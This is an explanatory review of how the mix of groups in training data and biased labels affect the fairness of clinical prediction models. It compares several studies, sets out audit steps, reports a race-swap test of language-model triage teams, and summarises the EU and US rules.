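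Balancing can also make a model worse, as *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports. In a heart-failure dataset, sex-balanced training data lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.0% overall and from 84.8% to 73.6% among men. In a coronary artery disease dataset, balancing raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7% and reduced the share of women's cases that the models missed from 24.9% to 4.8%. One suggested reason for the drop in accuracy in the heart-failure dataset is that the balanced data mixed patients whose signs of disease conflicted, as in the example of the two slopes.

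Even when a model learns a separate cutoff for each group, equal numbers may not be the right target. Borza and colleagues derive a formula for the expected difference in error between two groups, where n is the number of records from a group and σ is how noisy its outcomes are:

Expected difference = √(2/π) × (σ_A/√n_A − σ_B/√n_B)

The two groups have equal error from limited data when n_B/n_A = σ_B²/σ_A², where n is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in outcomes. If σ is twice as large in group B, that group needs four times as many records as group A, or 1,600 of a total of 2,000. The formula covers only this error, which shrinks to zero as both groups grow. Noisier outcomes would still cause more mistakes in group B.

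A group's share of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model serves that group. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict hospital deaths using MIMIC-III data that were 70.6% White and 9.6% Black. The model correctly predicted 50% of deaths among Black patients and 61% overall, but 83% among Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of Röösli and colleagues' cohort from the same database. The Hispanic figure is probably based on very few deaths.

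*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* suggests that uneven representation may explain why its model had a higher AUROC for White patients (0.901) than for Black patients (0.870). But women were also the smaller group, and the model's AUROC was higher for them (0.900) than for men (0.892). The models in *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection* performed best for Asian patients and patients of unrecorded race, although the training data included few of either. Because groups differ in more than their share of the data, isolating the effect of that share requires an experiment.

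### Experiments that change only the mix

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained 1,560 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The models learned only from images with no recorded disease and then gave high scores to images that looked unusual. The researchers varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number constant. The test sets had groups of equal size, and half of the images showed disease.

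Each group's score was a variant of AUROC that uses the sensitivity across all patients and the false-positive rate in that group alone. A group scores badly if the model tends to rate its healthy members as abnormal.

The correlation between a group's share of the training data and its score was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. For White patients alone it was 0.40, which suggests that Black patients' scores followed their share much more closely. A correlation near 1 means the results lie close to a straight line, but that line can be fairly flat. Going from no women to only women raised women's score by about 0.09, and going from no men to only men raised men's score by about 0.05.

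Training on equal shares of men and women did not produce equal scores for the two groups. In ChestX-ray14, the model scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women after balanced training. The scores for men and women were closest when women made up 70% of the training images in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in ChestX-ray14. Meissen and colleagues could test for racial gaps only between Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR, where their main model showed no significant gap after balanced training.

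Models that learn from disease labels can also depend on the mix of patients in their training data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes an earlier study, led by Larrazabal, that linked each sex's share of the training X-rays to a classifier's accuracy for that sex.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, argue that researchers overemphasize under-representation. In seven datasets, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data and left the test data unchanged. Five datasets covered subjects such as income and reoffending. The two medical ones were ChestX-ray14 and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs.

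In a shorter companion paper, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, removing every woman's X-ray widened the gap in sensitivity between men and women from 1 point to 6. Removing every photograph of dark skin widened the gap between light and dark skin from 9 points to 11. The paper says that only complete removal had a statistically significant effect, but its table also marks as significant the rise from 1 point to 4 after 20% of women's X-rays were removed.

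This experiment shows the effect of excluding a group, but not of balancing a skewed dataset. Dark skin initially made up only 14% of the Fitzpatrick17k images, and Ceccon and colleagues never raised its share. The original 9-point gap might shrink with more images of dark skin, or it might have another cause.

Borza and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data by drawing sets of 2,000 patients, in 200 different mixes of groups, from the records of intensive care patients at many US hospitals. Raising a group's share generally improved its AUROC or did not lower it, though the gains were often small. Age was the only trait for which any mix gave both groups the same AUROC. For ethnicity and gender, one group had the higher AUROC at every mix. They also tried adding patients from whichever group the model currently served worse, and across their datasets this often led to over-sampling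 the majority.

In census data on income, changing the mix of groups again had little effect, but a more flexible model helped. As Borza and colleagues allowed deeper decision trees and more rounds of fitting, the gaps between groups generally shrank at every mix, and overall accuracy tended to improve. This fits the two-slope example, where a model that can learn both slopes doesn't have to compromise between them.

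### When the extra patients come from other hospitals

Hospitals that need more data on minority patients often have to get it from elsewhere. Borza and colleagues simulated this by building the same mixes from whole hospitals' patients instead of drawing individuals from the full dataset. For ethnicity and gender, raising a group's share above its share of the test data now made the model worse for every group, including the over-sampled one. This is likely because extreme mixes depend on a few hospitals with unusual patients, so the model learns less about everyone else.

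Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this kind of data sharing in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one of 12 US hospitals, added 1,000 patients from another, and measured the change in accuracy on the first hospital's patients.

| Change in accuracy, averaged across hospitals | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
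| Best source added | +4.2 points | +2.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Median source added | +0.6 points | +0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Worst source added | −4.1 points | −3.4 points | −3.4 points |

At one hospital, every added data source raised accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly all lowered it for the "other" group. Tan and colleagues found no significant link between changes in a group's share of the training data and changes in the model's accuracy for that group. Choosing sources with more of the group's patients, or with more similar patients, didn't reliably help either.

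The lack of a link is weak evidence because many of the test groups were tiny. At one hospital, fewer than 2% of patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. The researchers also repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. The largest change was a fall of 4.2 points among Black patients with urgent admissions after the researchers added emergency patients. The dataset contains only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions, so the fall amounts to less than one patient.

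Tan and colleagues found a better predictor, mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. Adding a source helped most when it brought these two shares closer together. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If 10% of a group die and the model flags 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 85%. The relationship also concerns only accuracy. A model that flagged 10% of the group but chose entirely the wrong patients would have no discrepancy and would miss every death.

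They also recalibrated each model after adding data. They write that this improved the worst results, but in their table it did so only for White patients. The worst average change fell from −4.1 to −5.9 points for Black patients and from −3.4 to −13.0 points for the "other" group.

### Using a small sample to decide whom to add

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), try to work out in advance which patients' data to collect for training a model. Their method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct a group's records, then scores the group based on how the network's error falls as the sample grows. A higher score means the group is harder to learn. A developer compares the scores for each group and for both combined to decide whether to collect equal numbers or prioritize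 one group.

One study scored 1,024 chest X-rays with AEquity, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and used the scores to choose a training set of 30,000. With a standard image network, ResNet-50, the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. With a vision transformer, a newer and more accurate kind of network, the largest gaps barely changed.

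| Model and finding | White patients, before → after | Black patients, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, edema | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, enlarged heart | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, consolidation | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Vision transformer, pneumothorax | 0.818 → 0.808 | 0.744 → 0.737 |
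| Vision transformer, consolidation | 0.790 → 0.795 | 0.737 → 0.744 |
| Vision transformer, pneumonia | 0.778 → 0.778 | 0.771 → 0.784 |

The percentage reductions in the gap between groups are a poor measure of the benefit. The 96.5% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the gap was already small, and the 29% reduction was for consolidation, where the model became worse for both groups. The evidence of benefit is stronger for atelectasis and edema, because the model improved substantially for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For edema, it went from ranking White patients more accurately to ranking Black patients slightly more accurately. The intervals around the percentages, such as 49.3% to 49.5% for pneumothorax, are far too narrow given the uncertainty in the AUROCs.

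Gulamali and colleagues also trained the vision transformer on data that was simply balanced. For every finding, both groups' AUROCs stayed within 0.005 of their values under ordinary data collection.

### Equal numbers from 30 groups

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested balancing the training data for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The study used 17,883 stays from MIMIC-IV for training, 12.0% of which ended in death, and 4,400 for testing, with 494 deaths. It divided patients into 30 intersectional groups by ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or other), gender and insurance (Medicaid, Medicare or other).

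They first trained the model on all the training data. Then they cut every group to the size of the smallest, ignoring whether patients had died, and retrained only the last part of the network on this balanced sample. The earlier layers, which turn a patient's record into a summary, still reflected the original mix of groups.

The paper doesn't report the size of the balanced sample. The smallest group in the test data had nine patients. If the training data had similar proportions, the smallest group there had about 37, and 30 groups of that size would total about 1,100 of the 17,883 stays.

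Balancing reduced false alarms, and sensitivity stayed near its original level, at around 80% or higher in each insurance group.

| Insurance | Median false-positive rate, original model | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 23% | 18% |
| Medicare | 31% | 23% |
| Other | 23% | 18% |

All three groups benefited, but Medicare patients still had the most false alarms, though their gap from the other groups narrowed from 8 points to 5. The balanced data may not explain all of the improvement, because Al Noman and colleagues also replaced the model's single output layer with a larger set of layers. To separate the two effects, they would have had to retrain the new layers on an unbalanced sample of the same size.

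The researchers compared balancing with reweighting the training records. Reweighting produced high accuracy, a high AUROC and almost no false alarms, but it caught only about 15% to 45% of deaths in the typical run, depending on ethnicity. The original model and the other methods caught about 70% to 96%. Accuracy can be high despite so many missed deaths because deaths are uncommon. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be 88.8% accurate on these test data. The high AUROC means the reweighted model still ranked patients well, so a cutoff below the 0.5 they used would probably have caught many more deaths.

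Their intersectional results all come from the balanced model. The next table shows the ten groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, with Wilson intervals.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% (74–99%) | 12% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% (12–77%) | 19% |
| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 71% (61–79%) | 22% |
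| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 68% (53–80%) | 15% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 78% (69–85%) | 23% |
| White men, other insurance | 817 | 64 | 73% (62–83%) | 19% |
| Women of other ethnicity, Medicare | 129 | 24 | 92% (74–98%) | 37% |
| Women of other ethnicity, other insurance | 117 | 27 | 96% (82–99%) | 21% |
| Men of other ethnicity, Medicare | 153 | 26 | 100% (87–100%) | 34% |
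| Men of other ethnicity, other insurance | 207 | 27 | 100% (88–100%) | 23% |

Sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients as a whole, but Al Noman and colleagues point out that it was 94% for Black women with Medicare and 40% for Black women with other insurance. They acknowledge that the 40% estimate is imprecise. The model caught two of the five deaths in that group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. A Fisher's exact test comparing the two groups of women gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is unremarkable for a pair chosen after seeing the results, since the 17 groups with at least five deaths form 136 pairs.

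The differences in false alarms are based on many more patients. Among women in the "other" ethnicity category, the false alarm rate was 37% for those with Medicare and 21% for those with other insurance. An auditor who looked only at ethnicity would see a rate of 28% for everyone in that category.

White patients made up 68% of the test data, yet the model predicted only 74.7% of their deaths, compared with nearly all deaths in the "other" category. That category also had the most false alarms and the highest death rate (17.4%, compared with 10.1% for White patients).

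### Why equal numbers do not give equal error rates

A higher death rate can produce this pattern even if a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. Suppose a model assigns each patient either a low (5%) or high (40%) risk of death. These risks are correct in both groups, and staff act on every high-risk patient.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 600 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 400 |
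| Deaths | 120 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 30% |

The groups are equal in size, but the model misses a third of deaths in group A and about a sixth in group B. Group B has more high-risk patients, so the model flags more of its patients, which catches a larger share of its deaths but also produces more false alarms. Training on a different mix of groups would not help, because the model's risk estimates are already correct.

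A developer could also balance the outcome, so that half of each group's training records end in death, but this would distort the predicted risks. If the model uses each patient's group as an input, it would predict a risk of 28% for a patient in group A whose true risk is 5%, and 18% for a patient in group B with the same true risk. Group A's predicted risk rises more because the developer had to discard a larger share of its survivors. The developer would then need to recalibrate the model before anyone could use its predictions as risks.

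Afrose and colleagues changed the outcome rate in one group at a time. For Black patients, for example, they copied the records of those who died up to 19 times and chose the version of the model that worked best for that group. This raised sensitivity to deaths by 6% to 38% in the four poorly served groups they highlighted. Among patients under 30, it also caused enough false alarms to lower balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of deaths and survivals that the model predicted correctly.

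The model trained with copies of records from Black patients who died correctly predicted more deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients than the models trained with copies of records from patients in those groups who died. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training on more deaths, whatever the patients' race or ethnicity.

### Why more records cannot repair biased labels

If doctors record a disease in 80% of ill patients in group A and 60% of ill patients in group B, a true risk of 20% appears in the data as 16% in group A and 12% in group B. Doubling the number of group B patients makes the model's estimate of the 12% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 20%.

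Ceccon and colleagues tested wrong labels alongside missing records. They changed some positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data. The table shows the gap in sensitivity on test data with unchanged labels.

| Dataset and change to the training data | No change | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, women's records removed | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points | 6 points |
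| ChestX-ray14, women's positive labels changed | 1 point | 9 points | 40 points | 48 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark-skin records removed | 9 points | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark-skin positive labels changed | 9 points | 16 points | 21 points | 28 points |

Wrong labels did far more damage than missing records. The damage was greatest when other features strongly predicted a patient's group, because the model could then learn to predict fewer positives for that group alone. In the census income data, the effect of wrong labels weakened as Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely linked to gender.

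However, the percentages in the two kinds of experiment are not equivalent. Removing a woman's X-ray gives the model less information, while changing the X-ray's label gives the model false information. In practice, labels that miss 80% of one group's disease and none of the other's would be extreme.

Sometimes the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Gulamali and colleagues revisit a program that used predicted health costs to decide who needed extra care. The model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Afrose and colleagues cite the finding that Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same ranking. Using AEquity, Gulamali and colleagues found that high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly when cost defined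 the risk, but not when the number of active chronic conditions did. The remedy is to predict a different outcome, which requires no new patients.

### How far do the studies conflict?

| Study | What changed in the training data | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meissen and colleagues | Mix of groups, same total | Group's false alarms against everyone's sensitivity | Score followed share, but gaps by sex remained at equal shares |
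| Ceccon and colleagues | One group's records removed, smaller total | Gap in sensitivity | Mostly small changes |
| Borza and colleagues, by patient | Mix of groups, same total | AUROC in each group | Small gains for the group with a larger share |
| Borza and colleagues, by hospital | Mix of groups and of hospitals | AUROC in each group | Over-sampling by ethnicity or gender harmed every group |
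| Tan and colleagues | 1,000 patients from another source | Accuracy in each group | No significant link with share |
| Gulamali and colleagues | Choice of which patients to collect | Gap in AUROC | Gaps narrowed with ResNet-50, less consistently with a vision transformer |
| Al Noman and colleagues | Equal groups, smaller sample, new final layers | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Fewer false alarms, Medicare patients still worst on that measure |

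Meissen and colleagues and Ceccon and colleagues both varied the share of women in ChestX-ray14 and found effects of similar size in the same direction, though the comparison is rough because their scales differ. Meissen and colleagues' average slopes imply that going from equal shares to no women would lower women's score by about 0.045 and raise men's by about 0.025, widening the gap by 0.07. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing all women widened the gap in sensitivity by 5 points. The two teams seem to disagree most because Meissen and colleagues emphasized how regular the effect was, while Ceccon and colleagues emphasized how small it was.

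The studies that added whole hospitals don't contradict those that changed only the mix of patient groups, because data from a new hospital also differ in illnesses, death rates and recording habits. A developer can expect a modest benefit from adding patients of the under-represented group from the same hospital, but the benefit of adding patients from another hospital is much less certain.

For race, the results partly depend on the measure. In Meissen and colleagues' experiment, Black patients' scores seemed to follow their share of the training data. In Gulamali and colleagues' vision transformer, balancing hardly changed AUROC for either group. Meissen and colleagues' measure reflects whether healthy Black patients look abnormal compared with everyone else, while Gulamali and colleagues' measure compares Black patients only with one another. When Meissen and colleagues calculated ordinary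 AUROC within each sex and age group in ChestX-ray14, it also did not rise with the group's share.

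## How should an audit of skewed records be run and reported?

Balancing the training data can narrow a gap, leave it unchanged or widen it, so a developer has to audit the model again after each change. The same seven steps apply to audits of models and of records. The last column is for readers of a published audit, who usually see only what the auditor chose to report.

| Step | Reason | Sign that the auditor skipped it |
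|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the target population | "Over-represented" has no meaning without one | The report calls its data "diverse" or "representative" without saying of whom |
| 2. Fix the groups, measure, reference group and cutoff before seeing results | Each choice can change which group looks disadvantaged | The reference group is whichever group did best, or the cutoff comes from an extreme patient |
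| 3. Track each group through every exclusion | One exclusion can remove most of a small group | Only the final mix of patients appears |
| 4. Report patients and outcomes in each group, including patients of unknown race | Precision depends on these counts | Percentages appear without counts, or the groups do not add up to the total |
| 5. Compare rates, not totals | Totals grow with group size | The groups' ranking follows their size |
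| 6. Show results unweighted, weighted to the target population and over repeated draws | Each version can expose a different problem | One ranking comes from one sample |
| 7. State which conclusions hold in all versions | Readers need to separate findings from accidents of method | The summary repeats only the most striking result |

Group definitions matter as much as the cutoff in step 2. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a study that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 fairness papers, none of which matched the US census. It also cites evidence that small changes in these definitions can double a measured disparity.

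In step 6, a difference between the weighted and unweighted results suggests that the patients in the data differ from the target population in some recorded way. If repeated draws produce different rankings, the groups are too small or too similar to rank. A conclusion that holds in every version can still be wrong if the diagnoses are biased or an unrecorded factor affected which patients are in the data.

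### How exclusions change the mix of patients

*Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python package that automates step 3. The researcher lists the exclusions in order and chooses which traits to track. The software then draws a flow diagram showing how many patients remain after each exclusion and how the mix of those traits changes. Missing values get their own category, so patients of unknown race stay visible.

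Equiflow measures each change with the standardized mean difference (SMD). For a yes-or-no trait with share p₁ before an exclusion and p₂ after it:

SMD = (p₁ − p₂) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2)

Ellen and colleagues suggest that an SMD above 0.1, in either direction, may be a meaningful change. They demonstrate the package on a hypothetical study of whether troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, predicts death from sepsis. The data come from eICU, a database of intensive care patients at more than 200 US hospitals. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

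| Group | All patients | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin result available | Share of sepsis patients kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98,333 | 91,642 | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| Black | 14,705 | 13,216 | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Hispanic | 4,714 | 4,327 | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Asian | 2,152 | 1,988 | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Native American | 867 | 819 | 143 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Other or unknown | 5,979 | 5,497 | 822 | 33 | 4.0% |
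| Total | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 | 6.4% |

The first two exclusions barely changed the racial mix, but requiring a troponin result raised the White share from 78.0% to 85.3% and left only 11 Hispanic patients, far too few to audit. The remaining patients were also older and sicker. The standardized mean difference (SMD) for race was 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect, so an auditor should also check the counts.

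Ellen and colleagues link the shift to racial differences in who gets tested. They cite an analysis of 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of getting a troponin test were 0.92 times those of White patients. That difference is much too small to explain the odds ratio of about 0.22 in this example. Perhaps some hospitals did not send troponin results to the database, and those hospitals treated more of the Hispanic patients. An auditor could check this by drawing the diagram separately for each hospital.

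The second example in *Equiflow* uses MIMIC-IV. One exclusion step removed patients who had no creatinine result (a measure of kidney function) or who stayed in intensive care for less than 12 hours. Every SMD in that step was 0.03 or lower, but the step removed 15% of the deaths (743 of 4,881) and only 6% of the patients. That loss is too large for an auditor who wants to estimate sensitivity to deaths. The published table does not break these deaths down by race, so readers cannot tell which groups lost the most. Auditors should therefore track each group's outcomes, as well as its size, through the exclusions.

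Every table should have a separate row for patients of unknown race. Salarian and colleagues excluded MIMIC-III patients whose race was blank or recorded as "Unable to Obtain", but 15.2% of the final cohort is still listed as "Unknown".

### Applying the steps to an invented report

Suppose a hospital publishes this summary:

> We reviewed 4,750 patients with sepsis and complete records. Clinicians gave antibiotics late to 508 of them, including 400 White patients, who are therefore the most disadvantaged group. In a balanced sample of 150 patients per group, Asian patients had the highest rate of late treatment. Our data are diverse, so the findings should apply nationally.

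The summary presents results from one hospital's patients as results for the whole country. It does not define late treatment in hours, and the phrase "complete records" hides the exclusions. When asked, the hospital explains that it treated 7,000 patients with sepsis. Reviewers checked treatment times only for patients with a result from a lactate test, a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is. The hospital then excluded patients of unknown race.

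| | White | Black | Asian | Unknown race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Patients with a lactate result | 4,000 | 600 | 150 | 300 |
| Treated late | 400 | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| Unweighted rate | 10% | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Rate weighted to all patients with sepsis | 11% | 17% | 14% | 22% |

White patients have the highest total but the lowest rate. The weighted rates allow for missing lactate tests. All severely ill patients had the test, but many mildly ill patients did not. Among White patients with a result, treatment was late in 5% of the 2,000 severe cases and 15% of the 2,000 mild cases. The hospital had 3,000 mild cases among White patients, so each tested mild case counts 1.5 times, which raises the rate from 10% to 11%. This assumes that treatment was late as often in untested mild cases as in tested ones.

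The balanced sample included all 150 Asian patients, so their rate had to be 12%. They ranked worst only because the sample of Black patients contained unusually few late treatments, a result that would occur in about 7% of draws. If the auditor instead resamples each group at its original size, Black patients rank worst of the three groups about 84% of the time and Asian patients about 16%.

The gap between Black and White patients is 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8, and weighting widens it to 6 points. The gap between Asian and White patients is 2 points, but the interval runs from −3 to 7.

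Counting the patients of unknown race could reverse the first result only in an extreme case. If all 54 of them who were treated late were White and the other 246 were Black, the rates would be 11.2% for White patients and 10.6% for Black patients. Almost any realistic split would leave Black patients with the higher rate.

The hospital can therefore conclude that its clinicians treated sepsis late more often in Black patients than in White patients. It cannot tell how Asian patients compare, or whether other hospitals have the same gap.

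### Changing only the race in a record

The seven steps compare different patients, so differences in illness may explain part of any gap. A paired-record test avoids this problem for a model that receives a patient's race as an input. The tester copies a record, changes only the stated race, runs the model on each version and compares the results. Every group then contains the same patients, so differences in group size or illness cannot create a gap.

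Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran this test on teams of language models, using 120 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV. They made five versions of each record, four with the patient labeled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and one with no demographic label. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first chose a triage level independently, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then exchanged answers over two rounds. A final step combined their answers into one decision.

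They tested five models in four team designs. In one design, every copy received all the other answers. In the others, the copies exchanged answers around a ring, along a chain or through a central hub.

Switching the stated race from White to Black changed the initial triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Most changes made the Black version more urgent, by 99 to 11 for Llama and 63 to 26 for Phi-4. The teams' final decisions were also more urgent for the Black versions in all 20 combinations of model and design, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 triage levels. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five in every 100 patients up one level.

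Black patients are the privileged group on this measure. Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is still harmful because care depends on a label rather than need, and because unnecessary urgency uses up staff and beds.

An audit of accuracy would probably have missed the gap, because in the 60 cases used to check accuracy, the average error against the hospital's recorded triage level was almost the same for the Black and White versions. The models' explanations did not reveal it either. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers in a further run, none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed between versions mentioned race. Removing race words from the input to the final step hardly changed the gap, because the race label had already influenced the answers that this step combined.

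The evidence about team designs is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that, for every model, at least one design amplifies the initial gap. But the copies of a model give their initial answers before any exchange, so the design cannot affect them. Mistral's initial gap still varied from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four designs. This random variation is larger than the spread in its final gaps, which ranged from 0.019 to 0.069. All 20 combinations also used the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent results would be.

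### What a paired-record test misses

A paired-record test measures only the effect of the race label, because other cues to race, such as a patient's language, neighborhood or insurance, stay the same in every copy. If a model gives less urgent care to patients with Medicaid, and more Black patients have Medicaid, the test will not detect the resulting racial gap. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that insurance status can introduce the same bias as race, and note that algorithms can infer race without being trained to do so.

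A model that never receives the demographic label automatically passes a test that changes only that label. When Wang and colleagues used the version without a label for every copy, the gap was zero by construction. This removes the label's effect but doesn't test whether the model responds to the remaining cues.

The choice of cases also affects the result of a paired-record test, which balances the groups perfectly but can still use unrepresentative cases. Suppose the label changes the triage level in 10% of chest pain cases and 2% of injuries. If 80% of the test cases are chest pain and the rest are injuries, the label changes the level in 8.4% of cases overall. With the proportions reversed, it does so in 3.6%. Wang and colleagues' cases all came from one hospital's emergency department, so the gap they found may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

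The test also cannot show whether a model is less accurate for actual Black patients, whose illnesses and records may differ from those of White patients. An auditor needs to compare real groups to find that out.

### What fairness studies report and what guidelines ask for

Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024 and counted the traits each study used to define its groups.

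| Trait | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Sex | 67% |
| Race or ethnicity | 64% |
| Age | 36% |
| Any clinical trait, such as disease status | 14% |
| Insurance | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Education | 7% |

About a third of the studies did not compare racial or ethnic groups, and few looked at insurance, which can be a stand-in for race. The review's search covered one database and used the phrase "bias mitigation", so it may have missed studies that described their work differently. Its table does not show how many patients were in each group.

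Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford. The interviews identified 11 groups that might be at risk, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic traits. Such interviews are a practical way to choose groups to audit before seeing any results.

The most detailed guidance comes from STANDING Together, an international project that gathered views from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Alderman and colleagues present its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Several match the steps above:

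- Creators should describe the groups in the dataset, name any that are missing, and give the share of patients recorded as "unknown" or "other".
- Users should choose the groups of interest in advance and state which ones the data under-represent.
- Users should report performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty, then look for gaps in groups they had not chosen.
- Users should disclose any attempt to change performance across groups, such as separate cutoffs.
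- Users should check whether the data's limitations differ between groups, including patients of unknown race.

The recommendations are voluntary, though funders and regulators can require them. Users who follow them compare each group with the other groups and with the overall result. An auditor should give more weight to the comparisons between groups, because the overall result depends on the dataset's mix of patients.

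### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's intended purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits the qualifiers, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. The law ties representativeness to a purpose, as step 1 does, but a test set could match the intended patients' proportions and still include too few people from a small group to audit results for that group.

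This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and set two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

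The duty may never apply directly to medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

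The amendment also affects who can run an audit by race in Europe, where data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Its new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. It gives similar permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They must keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions could make the analysis hard for an outside auditor to repeat, which is another reason to publish full counts for each group.

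Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care in the United States. A rule issued under it by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024 covers discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care. As issued, the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that looked only for race among a tool's inputs would overlook tools that rely on stand-ins such as insurance. The rule does not set a standard for how representative a tool's data must be. Federal AI policy has changed since 2024, so hospitals should check the current text.
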